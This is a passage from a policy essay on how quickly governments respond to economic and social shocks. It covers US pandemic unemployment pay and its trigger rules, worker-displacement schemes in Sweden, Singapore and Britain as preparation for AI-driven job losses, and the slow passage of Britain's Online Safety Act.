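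People usually object that universal help costs too much to pass. Prasad, who thinks it is the right policy, gives three examples. Richard Nixon wanted to replace trade assistance with more generous help for all unemployed workers, but could not find a version that satisfied both progressives and conservatives. Bill Clinton dropped the idea to concentrate on the deficit. Barack Obama proposed universal training in 2012 but lost it to budget cuts. Such programmes look unaffordable in recessions and unnecessary in good times.

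The cost objection is serious. At $27,000 each, helping a million people a year would cost $27 billion, while the trade programme spent less than $1 billion a year after 2009. Supporters of targeted help can also argue that the government owes more to people who lost their jobs because of its own trade policy, and that workers displaced by imports seem in some respects to suffer more than others. Leibenluft accepts part of this and would supplement a universal programme with extra support for groups with special difficulties.

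The objection is much weaker against wage insurance, which appears to have paid for itself. But fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for the American scheme. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that if a much larger share of job applicants had the subsidy, employers might capture some of the benefit by offering lower wages. Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who cannot find a job.

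Prasad recommends apprenticeships, in which employers pay most of the cost and train people for jobs that already exist rather than jobs that may never appear. The number of registered apprenticeships in the United States has risen by 75% in ten years, with support from both parties. But apprenticeships depend on employers who want to hire, so they would probably be scarcest when displaced workers needed them most.

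## Unemployment pay in the 2020 pandemic

The unemployment pay that Congress approved in March 2020 is evidence that governments don't always act late. Congress passed the programme in two weeks, and some people received money within days. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a far smaller programme, took seven years to approve its first workers.

### From the emergency to the first payments

Donald Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020, and Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March. The Act added three main benefits to ordinary unemployment insurance. Everyone on unemployment pay got an extra $600 a week. People who had used up their benefits got up to 13 more weeks. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance paid the self-employed, gig workers and others whom the ordinary system excludes.

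The share of unemployed workers who filed for unemployment benefits fell from 54.6% in 1958 to 28.1% in 2019, according to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*.

States run unemployment insurance, so each had to set up the new benefits itself. The average delays in the table come from *COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the U.S. Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, and the spending totals come from the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026).

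| Benefit | Average time from the Act to a state's first payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly supplement | 25 days | $443.6 billion |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | 38 days | $131.8 billion |
| Extra weeks | 50 days | $85.3 billion |

States took from 3 to 111 days to start paying one of these benefits. The decision lag was 14 days from the emergency declaration, and the delivery lag for the supplement was typically under four weeks. The three benefits cost about $661 billion.

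The payments seem to have worked. The Census Bureau estimated that unemployment insurance kept 5.5 million people out of poverty in 2020. Research that Anthropic cites found that extending the duration of benefits during the pandemic and the 2007–2009 recession helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage them from looking for work.

Congress was slower to renew the help than to create it. The $600 supplement expired in late July 2020, and Congress did not replace it until 27 December, when it approved $300 a week. Trump covered six weeks of the gap with disaster-relief money. In 2021, 26 states announced that they would leave some or all of the programmes before the September expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits* (2022). Temporary help needs a new decision every time it runs out, so passing the first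 law quickly did not ensure that the help would continue.

### Why everyone got the same $600

Most states replace about half of a worker's former wage, up to a maximum. Congress could have raised this to full pay, but states would then have had to calculate a different supplement for each person, and many of their computer systems were too old to do so. Officials in 17 of 50 states told the Office of Inspector General that their systems could not process parts of the Act when Congress passed it.

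Paying the $600 supplement as a flat sum largely avoided the problem. States that had modernised their systems started the extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner, on average, than states still planning to modernise, and started Pandemic Unemployment Assistance 8 days sooner, but they started the supplement no sooner.

The drawback was that many people received more than they had earned at work. Someone who used to earn $700 a week could get $350 from the state plus the $600, or $950 in total. Where a state replaced half of wages, anyone who had earned less than $1,200 a week received more than their old wage.

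### Who waited

A state could make its first payment while most of its claimants were still waiting. The Labor Department expects states to pay 87% of new claimants within two or three weeks. From April 2020 to March 2021, only 5 of 53 state and territorial agencies met that standard for regular benefits, according to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022). At least 6.2 million of 29 million eligible people, or 21%, waited a month or more. Minnesota paid 90% of claimants on time, while Florida paid 39%. After the first rush, the share of claimants paid on time fell from 67% in April to June 2020 to 51% in the next three months.

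These figures leave out people, possibly millions, who gave up trying to apply. Callers in Florida and Wyoming sometimes waited more than eight hours, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GAO tags unemployment insurance as 'high risk'* (2022). In Wisconsin, 43% of white applicants for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance received it, compared with 22% of Black applicants. PBS Wisconsin reported that the state's computers could not answer phones and print benefit cheques at the same time.

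Some delay was unavoidable, since new claims from March to May 2020 were 10 to almost 25 times as high as a year earlier in the six states studied in GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022). But states also entered the pandemic with fewer staff. Federal funding for running the system depends partly on the number of claims, and it fell by 21% between 2010 and 2019 as unemployment declined. This leaves the system at its weakest after a long period of growth, when the next recession may be close. Georgia had cut its unemployment insurance staff by 32% in six years, according to Axios' *Georgia left thousands waiting for COVID unemployment aid* (2022). More than 37,000 people there waited over 120 days for a first payment.

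### Fraud and error

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. Even the lower figure is more than the government spent on the extra weeks of benefits. The Labor Department replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), but it did not dispute that fraud had been rampant early on. By May 2023 states had recovered only $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments.

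Mistakes were more common than fraud. The Office of Inspector General examined payments in California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan from late March to September 2020. It estimated that 42% of the money from the supplement and Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was paid improperly, including 14% that went to likely fraudsters. Not all of the remaining 28% was a loss, because auditors count a payment as improper if the state lacks the documents to justify it. Michigan had the highest rate, 68%, largely because it at first failed to ask applicants to confirm that they were able and available to work.

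Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was especially vulnerable to fraud because applicants could at first certify their own eligibility. Congress did not require proof of previous work until the December 2020 law. More than half of the agencies that answered the auditors' survey had suspended some checks to pay people faster, but many of them still paid late. Better computers would probably have reduced both fraud and delays, since a system that can verify identities automatically needs fewer staff to check claims by hand.

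### The trigger of 1970

Congress had tried to make emergency laws like the CARES Act less necessary. The Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, is supposed to lengthen unemployment pay in a recession without a new vote. It works as follows:

1. A worker uses up regular benefits, which last up to 26 weeks in most states.
2. If unemployment in the state has passed a trigger, the worker can receive up to 13 more weeks, or 20 in some cases.
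3. The state and the federal government each pay half.
4. When the trigger switches off, payments stop for everyone at once, including people who have only just started their extra weeks. They cannot restart for at least 13 weeks.

The triggers use two measures of unemployment. The insured rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of workers in insured jobs, averaged over 13 weeks. The total rate is the ordinary unemployment rate, averaged over three months.

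| Trigger | Level needed | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required in every state | Insured rate of 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the past two years | 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of 6% | None | 13 |
| Optional | Total rate of 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the past two years | 13 |
| Optional, high unemployment | Total rate of 8% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the past two years | 20 |

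The required trigger is hard to reach because the insured unemployment rate leaves out the self-employed, people looking for a first job, and anyone who has used up regular benefits. As a recession continues, people who exhaust their benefits drop out of the count, which can switch off the trigger even though it is meant to help them.

The total rate avoids this problem, but states have a financial reason not to adopt it because they pay half the cost. During the pandemic, the federal government temporarily paid the full cost, and 13 states adopted the total rate only for as long as that funding lasted. The number of extra weeks also depends on how many weeks of regular benefits a state offers. Alabama offers at most 14, so it would add only 7 under the basic rule described in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*

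Most states do not reach the trigger for Extended Benefits in most recessions, and Congress has passed temporary extensions seven times since the programme began. It passed none for the recession that started in January 1980, when the programme still had a national trigger that switched on payments in every state. Congress abolished that trigger in 1981.

### Arizona in 2011 and 2020

Arizona's unemployment rate averaged 9.3% over the three months used in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011-38* (2011) for October 2011. That was well above the 8% needed for 20 extra weeks of benefits, but Arizona's unemployed got none because the rate also had to be at least 1.1 times its level one or two years earlier. It was 94% of its level a year earlier and 93% of its level two years earlier, which imply rates of about 9.9% and 10%. To qualify, Arizona would have needed a rate of about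 10.9% (9.9 × 1.1).

Alabama, at 9.9%, did pay 20 weeks. It used temporary rules that let states compare the current rate with the rate three years earlier, before the worst of the recession. Arizona's rate was 155% of its rate three years earlier, so it would have passed easily on that comparison.

Arizona lost Extended Benefits on 12 December 2020 for a different reason. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020) lists the state's insured unemployment rate as 4.78%, almost six times the average of the two previous years but just under the required 5%. Its total unemployment rate was 6.9%, or 150% of the previous year's, which would have passed the optional test. The total rate rose to 7.4% two weeks later, but the benefits did not resume. California, at 9.4%, was still paying 20 weeks of benefits.

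A reformed trigger could have kept Arizona's benefits going both times. The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), a bill introduced that July, would make the federal government pay the full cost and require every state to use the total rate. The number of extra weeks would increase in steps as unemployment passed 5.5%, 6.5%, 7.5% and 8.5%, to a maximum of 52. Based only on its unemployment rate, Arizona would have reached the top step in October 2011 and the second in December 2020. A national trigger would also switch on at 5.5%.

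This would be a large improvement for ordinary recessions, but even 5.5% may be too high for job losses caused by AI. In the "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that Anthropic's economists describe, national unemployment reaches only about 4.75%. The bill would also pay $250 a week to new jobseekers and the self-employed, which might matter more to young people who can't find a first job.

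### Modernisation and the withdrawn grants

In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion to improve the unemployment system, but it took back half in the 2023 deal to raise the debt ceiling. According to a letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2025), the Labor Department awarded states and territories more than $780 million for work that included preventing fraud, making benefits easier to access and introducing new computer systems.

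In May 2025 the department cancelled every active grant, withdrawing about $400 million. It called the spending wasteful and objected to projects meant to promote equity. Axios' *White House cuts aid for state unemployment systems* (2025) found that such projects accounted for about 28% of the money granted to states.

The department could more fairly have complained about slow progress. Andrew Stettner, who had led the modernisation work, told Axios that by December 2024 states had spent only $2 million of the $204 million set aside for computer systems (also reported by Newsmax, 2025). But he said states were in the middle of planning and buying the new systems, and were now "holding the bag for finishing." Cancelling the grants at that stage saved money but probably wasted much of the preparation.

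States' readiness in 2026 is therefore uneven, and probably poor in many places. Anthropic said in June that the system was not sufficiently prepared for a large shock and that many states still used old computers. Most states' finances look healthier. By mid-2026 only California still owed the federal government money it had borrowed to pay benefits, a debt of $18.7 billion. No state has paid Extended Benefits for any period since April 2022, so the system has not faced heavy demand since the pandemic.

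Congress has focused more on past fraud than on preparing for the next recession. In 2025 and 2026 the House passed two bills that would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring pandemic fraud cases. The only change to unemployment insurance that became law between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 stops federal benefits for people who earned $1 million or more in the year used to assess their claim.

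### How far the comparison with AI holds

The pandemic was unusually easy for governments to recognise. Americans filed more than 57 million new claims for regular benefits or Pandemic Unemployment Assistance between 28 March and 1 August 2020, compared with 11 million new claims for regular benefits in all of 2019. The cause was clear without an economic study. By contrast, economists have spent years disputing how much of the decline in young people's employment is due to AI.

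It was also hard to blame the unemployed or their employers for job losses caused by a virus and orders to close businesses. A firm that replaces staff with software, however, has chosen to do so, and politicians can reasonably disagree about whether the firm, the AI developer or the taxpayer should pay for the consequences.

Perhaps most importantly, people expected the pandemic to end. Congress could promise generous help because it assumed that most workers would soon return to similar jobs. If AI removes jobs permanently, an extra 13 or even 52 weeks of income gives people time to look for other work but does not replace what they have lost. Congress would find it much harder to promise help without an end date.

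Unlike trade assistance, unemployment insurance doesn't require a finding about what caused a job loss. If AI led to mass layoffs within a few months, the existing system could start paying many of the people affected, and Congress might add to it quickly, as it did in 2020.

A slow decline would be much more likely to go unanswered. Suppose AI raises a state's unemployment rate from 5% by a quarter of a percentage point each year. After six years it reaches 6.5%, the level the optional trigger requires, but the trigger does not fire because that is only 108% of the 6% recorded two years earlier. After twelve years unemployment is 8%, and the trigger still has not fired.

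## Support for displaced workers in Sweden, Singapore and Britain

In Sweden, help can start after a single redundancy notice, and no one has to establish whether imports, software or bad management caused it. American Extended Benefits, by contrast, start when a state's unemployment rate rises far enough.

### Sweden's job security councils

A job security council is a non-profit body that employers and unions set up by collective agreement to help people who lose their jobs. TRR, the council for office workers in private firms, dates from 1974. TSL has served manual workers in private firms since 2004, and central and local government have their own councils. Employers and unions share control of the boards, and employers fund the councils. For many years employers contributed about 0.3% of payroll, or SEK 1,200 a year for a worker earning SEK 400,000.

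A typical redundancy goes as follows:

1. An employer that plans to lay off at least five people informs the Public Employment Service two to six months ahead.
2. The employer negotiates with the union over who will go, then gives each worker between one and six months' notice, depending on length of service.
3. The worker registers with the council, often while still in the old job, and meets an adviser.
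4. The adviser helps with applications, interviews and the choice of a new occupation, and the council may pay for a short course.
5. Some older office workers with long service also receive money on top of unemployment insurance, which brings their income to about 70% of their former pay for the first six months.

There is almost no delay in recognizing that these workers need help or in deciding to provide it, and help may arrive before they lose their jobs. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, help often came months after the layoff.

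According to a 2015 OECD review, about 85% of displaced Swedish workers found a new job within a year, among the highest shares in the countries it compared. The councils' contribution is much harder to measure. Their clients have held steady jobs, so many would have found work anyway, and the long notice periods give everyone time to look. The conflicting evaluations of American retraining show how much the answer can depend on the group with which participants are compared.

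The councils have also never served everyone equally. TRR employs its own advisers, while TSL has bought services from outside contractors, and manual workers have generally received less help. Until 2022, people whose employers had no collective agreement got nothing from the councils, and many on short temporary contracts didn't qualify. Sweden's overall unemployment rate was still close to 9% in 2025, one of the highest in the European Union. Many of the unemployed, especially recent immigrants and young people, had no steady job to lose, so they couldn't get help that depended on being laid off.

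### The 2022 reform

In 2022 Sweden filled some of these gaps. A public body now gives basic advice and guidance to workers without a collective agreement, if they have worked enough over the previous two years. Parliament also created a study grant for people in mid-career, whether or not they have lost a job. It pays 80% of former wages, subject to a cap, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants must be about 27 to 62 years old and have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years.

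The reform gave employers looser rules on dismissal in exchange for a better chance for workers to retrain. The parties supporting the government agreed in January 2019 to change the dismissal rules. The main employers' confederation and several large unions then negotiated the details, and parliament passed the laws in June 2022. Even though Sweden already had a good system, changing it took nearly three and a half years, but there was no emergency to speed up the process.

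The grant was also slow to reach people at first. Applications opened in October 2022 for courses starting in the new year, and the student finance agency received far more than it could process quickly. Many people waited months for a decision, and some had to choose whether to start a course before they knew if they could afford it. The grant might still be the most useful part of the Swedish system for people displaced by AI, because an adviser and a short course are little help to someone whose whole occupation is shrinking.

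### SkillsFuture and Singapore's jobseeker payment

Singapore began with training and added income support later. Since January 2016, its national SkillsFuture programme has given every citizen aged 25 or over a S$500 credit for approved courses. In May 2024 the government gave citizens aged 40 and over another S$4,000 to spend only on courses that officials consider more likely to lead to a job. People who take a long full-time course can also claim half of their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for a lifetime total of up to two years.

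For decades Singapore's government resisted paying people for being unemployed because it thought this would discourage work. It made an exception during the pandemic with temporary grants. In August 2024 Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, announced a permanent payment, and applications opened in April 2025. A jobseeker can receive S$1,500 in the first month, S$1,250 in the second, S$1,000 in the third and S$750 in each of the next three, or S$6,000 in total. To keep receiving it, people must show each month that they are applying for jobs, attending courses or seeing a career adviser.

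The conditions exclude many people. Applicants must have lost their job involuntarily, worked for at least six of the past 12 months and earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average. They must also live in a home worth less than a set amount. Officials expected about 60,000 people a year to qualify, at a cost of more than S$200 million.

The income limit is close to the median wage, so about half the workforce earns too much to qualify. The limit makes sense if the aim is to prevent hardship, but it is poorly suited to job losses from AI, since many of the most exposed occupations are well paid. An accountant on S$7,000 a month who loses her job to software gets no payment. She could still use her training credit and, if she enrols full-time, receive the training allowance.

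About 260,000 people used the training credit in 2024, roughly one in ten of those eligible, and some were probably hurrying to spend an earlier top-up before it expired. In surveys by the agency that runs SkillsFuture, most trainees say their course helped them at work. This is weak evidence that the courses help, because trainees can't know what they would have earned without them. Some of the money spent on training has also failed to reach trainees. In 2017 the agency discovered that a criminal syndicate had used forged documents to obtain almost S$40 million in course subsidies.

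In February 2026 Singapore's government added a measure specifically for AI, promising six months' free use of premium AI tools to citizens who take selected AI courses. This may well make people better at their jobs, but it does less for someone whose employer has decided it needs fewer people in that job, however well they use the tools.

### Britain's AI and jobs unit

Britain also has some standing support for displaced workers. People can claim benefits whatever the reason they lost their jobs, and jobcentre staff sometimes visit a firm before redundancies take effect. But the insurance benefit for jobseekers pays less than £100 a week and lasts only six months, so a laid-off programmer or paralegal loses most of her income at once. The preparations for AI that ministers described in 2026 were mainly research and training.

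On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit, intended to shorten the recognition lag. Markson (2026) reported in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* that the unit would monitor AI's effects on the economy and advise when new policies were needed, with help from a panel of business and union experts. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) had recommended a unit of this kind in a review whose final report came out in January 2025, a year before the announcement.

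In July the MP Justin Madders told ministers that there had been little information about the unit apart from the January press release, and asked how many people worked in it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, didn't give a number but said that the unit had grown into the AI Economics Institute, had published its first significant work a few weeks earlier and was recruiting (transcript, Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Simon Johnson, who wrote about the handloom weavers with Acemoglu, chairs the institute.

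The institute has tried to avoid the long wait for official statistics by working with private data providers to track jobs in close to real time. Narayan told the committee that British data showed no net job loss and no systematic pattern by age, gender or region, but he saw "good reasons for people to be worried". He said AI companies had needed about 180 days to add $1 billion of revenue in 2023 and now needed less than two days. Measures of exposure to AI also suggested that, unlike earlier technologies, it would affect highly paid office work most, including work that many women do.

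UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), a written answer from the work and pensions department on 30 November, lists an extra £23 million for the institute, an AI taskforce launched in July, and AI training or placements for more than 400,000 young people. It also repeats the aim of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. The free courses meant to meet that target began in June 2025 and expanded on the day Kendall announced the unit, according to the OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026), which lists 23 large technology companies as partners.

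Ministers have justified the training mostly by its effect on growth. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told the committee in July that if it made 10 million people 1% more productive, the economy would gain about £7.5 billion. That would be £750 a person, a good return on a free course, but the gain depends on all 10 million still having jobs. Britain's support for young people is better aimed at the problem suggested by the American payroll data, because neither the Swedish study grant nor the Singaporean payment is open to someone who has never had a job.

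### From "doomerism" to a new conversation

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and in his first week abolished the science and technology department, which had worked on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, reported on 21 July that Narayan would attend cabinet. But Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology as now scattered across government.

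On 1 October the AI minister was still warning against too much gloom. Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported his view that the government needed a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". By the end of November the prime minister sounded much more worried. Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, that it was "unbelievable how the salience of this issue has changed" in his four months in office. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet, and said he was now extremely relieved that he had, according to Freedman (2026), in *What's Plan B?*

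Burnham had changed his mind mainly because of security. At that hearing on 30 November, transcribed in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he opened by describing an AI-enabled attack on the work and pensions department. He then read from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He announced a "new conversation" based on four principles, which Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, lists as human control, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. None deals specifically with jobs, and Khan points out that the government had not committed to new AI laws.

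The attack also disrupted benefit claims. Officials took services offline as a precaution, and although regular payments continued, people could not make new claims or update existing ones online. The disruption may have been brief, but a benefits system has to handle many new claims in a wave of layoffs. When American states could not do so in 2020, people faced long waits.

### Kendall's criticism and Shafik's doubts

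Kendall, who was no longer in the cabinet, published the essay *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) on the day Burnham gave evidence. She wrote that Britain would succeed with AI only if the government made it a top priority, and that "this has not been the case so far." She called the effect on jobs "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern" than the existential risks that had dominated public debate. Now that there was no dedicated department, she wanted a named AI minister in every department, as there had been for Brexit.

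She also criticised a recent report on youth unemployment by Alan Milburn, a former minister, for assuming that there will be plenty of jobs for young people. Freedman, who had made the same criticism, notes that Milburn accepts that AI could have a large effect but offers no alternative plan in case it does.

Kendall had run the technology department until the summer, so her criticism applies partly to her own record. It could still be right, and she probably knew better than most how little was ready. Appointing more ministers with AI in their titles, as she proposed, could shorten the recognition lag and perhaps the decision lag, but it would not by itself give displaced workers any income. The government would still have to decide on the missing Plan B.

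Minouche Shafik, an economist, sits on the British prime minister's Council of Economic Advisers. At an event at Chatham House, an international affairs think tank, she said that fears of mass unemployment were out of proportion to the evidence and that some technology executives and investors were amplifying them, according to HRreview's *Labour market yet to show major AI impact on jobs*.

She is right about the current data, and her view agrees with what Narayan told MPs in July. It would be a good reason not to start paying large new benefits now, but it is a weaker reason not to design them, because an unused plan costs little. The Government Office for Science's "transformation economy" scenario for 2030 would require such a plan. In it, only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work, and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Freedman finds the scenario entirely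 plausible and guesses that youth unemployment could then reach 30 to 40%. In early December officials were reportedly scrambling to add AI policies to the government's ten-year plan.

### How much of the decision lag a standing system removes

A standing system removes nearly all of the delay in getting help that already exists. A Swede with a redundancy notice and a Singaporean who meets the conditions can both apply without waiting for politicians to act or economists to find out why they lost their jobs. In this respect, both countries are well ahead of Britain and of any scheme that has to attribute job losses to AI.

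Countries that already support displaced workers are still slow whenever that support has to change. Sweden spent over three years negotiating its study grant, and Singapore had no permanent jobseeker payment until 2025. But both countries could take this time in fairly normal conditions, while older forms of help kept running. A government that starts from nothing has to design the programme, find the money and build the computer systems while people wait for help.

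Both systems also miss the harm done when firms stop hiring trainees. Nobody receives a redundancy notice, and the young people affected often lack the work history that both countries require for support. A standing system can therefore respond very quickly when an experienced accountant is laid off, yet do almost nothing for young people who can't get trainee jobs in accounting.

### A much larger shock

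According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the most extreme of Anthropic's published scenarios for AI's effect on the American economy combines growth of 15.4% a year with unemployment of 12% overall and 18% among "cognitive" workers. Both standing systems would struggle with job losses on that scale, though for different reasons.

Employers fund Sweden's councils with a share of their payroll, so there is less money for each displaced worker when layoffs rise. If employers contribute 0.3% of wages and 1% of workers lose their jobs each year, the councils can spend 30% of an average annual wage on each person, or about 16 weeks' pay. If 5% lose their jobs, that falls to 6%, or about three weeks' pay, and slightly less as the wage bill shrinks. Reserves could cover a bad year or two, but not a permanent rise in job losses. Employers would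 have to agree to contribute more while many of them were cutting staff.

The main limit, though, is the number of vacancies rather than money, because advisers can help people find jobs but can't create them. TRR had been operating for 16 years when Sweden entered a severe recession in the early 1990s, and unemployment still rose from under 2% in 1990 to more than 8% in 1993. If only half of displaced workers could find new jobs, as in the British scenario, the councils couldn't maintain their success rate of about 85%, however good their advisers were.

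Singapore could more easily afford a larger rise in claims. If 300,000 people a year, five times as many as officials expected to qualify, each received the full S$6,000, the scheme would cost S$1.8 billion, in a national budget of more than S$100 billion. The scheme would probably survive, but the payments are small and end after six months, so they would not replace much of the income people had lost. The government would also come under pressure to raise the income limit once large numbers of professionals were out of work.

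Growth of 15.4% a year would in principle leave plenty of money to help displaced workers, provided the government taxed profits and not mainly wages. The Bennett School is sceptical of such growth because forecasts of this kind start from what AI can produce and rarely account for what people will want from it. The worst outcome for a government would be job losses without the growth, because a system designed for ordinary years would then have to support the displaced workers with no extra revenue.

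### What other countries could copy

Sweden's councils grew out of unusually strong unions and employers' associations. Collective agreements cover nearly nine in ten Swedish employees, whereas only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so American employers and unions could not easily build anything similar across the whole economy. Joint control gives both sides a reason to keep the councils going and partly protects them from a hostile government. The Swedish parliament doesn't fund TRR, so it could not let it lapse as Congress did with trade assistance.

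Singapore has different advantages from Sweden's. One party has governed since 1959, so ministers can plan a programme over several years and expect to be in office to run it. A compulsory savings system already records most citizens' wages, which makes it easier to check claims quickly than it was for many American states in 2020. More than a third of the workforce are foreigners on work passes, who cannot claim the jobseeker payment and usually have to leave if they don't find another job. Some of the unemployment caused by any shock would therefore move abroad. Larger countries mostly can't rely on this, and arguably shouldn't try to.

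Some parts of Sweden's system would be easier to copy. Any government could require earlier notice of layoffs and send an adviser as soon as it receives that notice. Sweden's reform is the best evidence that such help doesn't depend entirely on unions, since the state now offers basic support to people whose employers never signed a collective agreement. Britain's jobcentres already visit some firms before redundancies, so Britain would be extending an existing service. Paying people 80% of their wages to study for most of a year would be a much bigger step, and no British minister had proposed it by early December 2026.

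## Laws to protect children from social media and AI chatbots

AI affects more than jobs. Several families blame chatbots for the deaths of their children, and many people had earlier blamed social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. Benefits and retraining don't help with either problem. Governments can instead pass laws to protect children, so the delivery lag here is the time between a law passing and companies having to obey it.

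### Early studies and the Facebook leak

Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression". In 2013 psychologists who texted 82 young adults five times a day for two weeks found that the more they used Facebook between messages, the worse they felt at the next one. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues linked a rise in teenage depression since about 2010 to time spent on screens. These studies were small or showed only correlations, but they gave governments an early warning.

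Politicians in Washington paid far more attention to a leak. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. A 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owned, read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the survey's 12 topics, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it harmed. The reply was fair, but the survey recorded only what girls believed about Instagram, so it couldn't establish how Instagram had affected them.

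Stronger evidence came out in November 2025, in court filings by American school districts suing Meta, Facebook's parent company. In a 2020 project, Meta's researchers had people stop using Facebook for a week, and the participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing it and says the method was flawed. The participants may indeed have felt better partly because they expected to, but outside researchers could have judged that if Meta had published the study.

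Haugen testified to the Senate three weeks after the first articles, and two senators introduced a bill within five months. The slides were weaker evidence than some published research, but they suggested that the company had known about a harm and kept quiet. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their research on jobs. That makes the research easier to check, but it is unlikely to cause as much anger as the slides did.

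### Whether social media caused the decline

Teenagers' mental health got worse. In the US government's survey of high-school students, the share reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021, then slipped to 40% in 2023. Smartphones and Instagram spread over the same period, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames them in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* credits the book with a "huge contribution" to raising the alarm.

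Facebook's launch provides better evidence than the timing. The site reached American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had it with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. They found that access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. In a 2018 experiment, economists led by Hunt Allcott paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants' wellbeing improved by a similar amount, though neither study involved 13-year-olds or TikTok.

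However, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviews of reviews have found "only small associations" between social media and adolescent mental health. Even these associations may overstate social media's effect, because unhappy teenagers may go online more. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

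Haidt responds that most studies compare individuals, while social media changes the life of a whole group. A girl who deletes Instagram while her friends stay on it may feel worse, even if the entire class would be happier without it. His argument is plausible but very hard to test without something like a national ban.

A small average effect can also hide severe harm to a few people. If social media made one teenager in fifty seriously depressed and did not affect the rest, the average would barely change. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) rejects a simple screen-time model and relates the risk more to how vulnerable the teenager is, what they see and whether their use is compulsive. Social media probably does a little harm on average and a lot to some teenagers, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the decline in teenagers' mental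 health.

### Acting in time when the cause is contested

The test of whether a response is in time assumes that someone can say when the harm began and what caused it. If they can't, a government has to act on a probability or wait. Acting now is worthwhile if

p × e × H > C

where p is the probability that social media causes the harm, H is the harm it would do while the government waited for better evidence, e is the share of that harm the law would prevent, and C is the cost of the law. The cost includes friendships and support that some teenagers would lose, and the privacy people give up in age checks. A government doesn't need to be certain, since a p of 0.4 may be enough if H is large. But if most platforms ignore the law, e is close to zero, and then even a well-founded fear can't justify much cost.

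Governments that wait for long-term evidence risk acting too late to help today's young teenagers. A good long-term study takes roughly three years to plan, run and publish, and by then a 13-year-old is 16.

Governments can act against some harms, such as grooming, without resolving the scientific dispute over national trends in depression. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites a study for the Australian government in which about 14% of children aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming behaviour. A ban on social media accounts needs more justification than action against grooming, because it also blocks harmless or helpful uses.

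### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain began by requiring online platforms to deal with particular kinds of content. The government published a green paper, or consultation document, in October 2017. The next month Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died after viewing large amounts of online material about self-harm and suicide. In 2022 a coroner concluded that this material had contributed to her death.

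In May 2018 ministers promised a fuller white paper, according to IICSA, the official inquiry into child sexual abuse. It appeared in April 2019 and proposed a "duty of care", based on an idea from the foundation Carnegie UK. By the time the government settled its policy in December 2020, the department in charge had its fifth minister since the green paper. A draft bill followed in May 2021. O'Loughlin's *Online Safety Bill*, written while the bill was before Parliament, describes it as stuck in "a state of limbo". The Act became law in October 2023.

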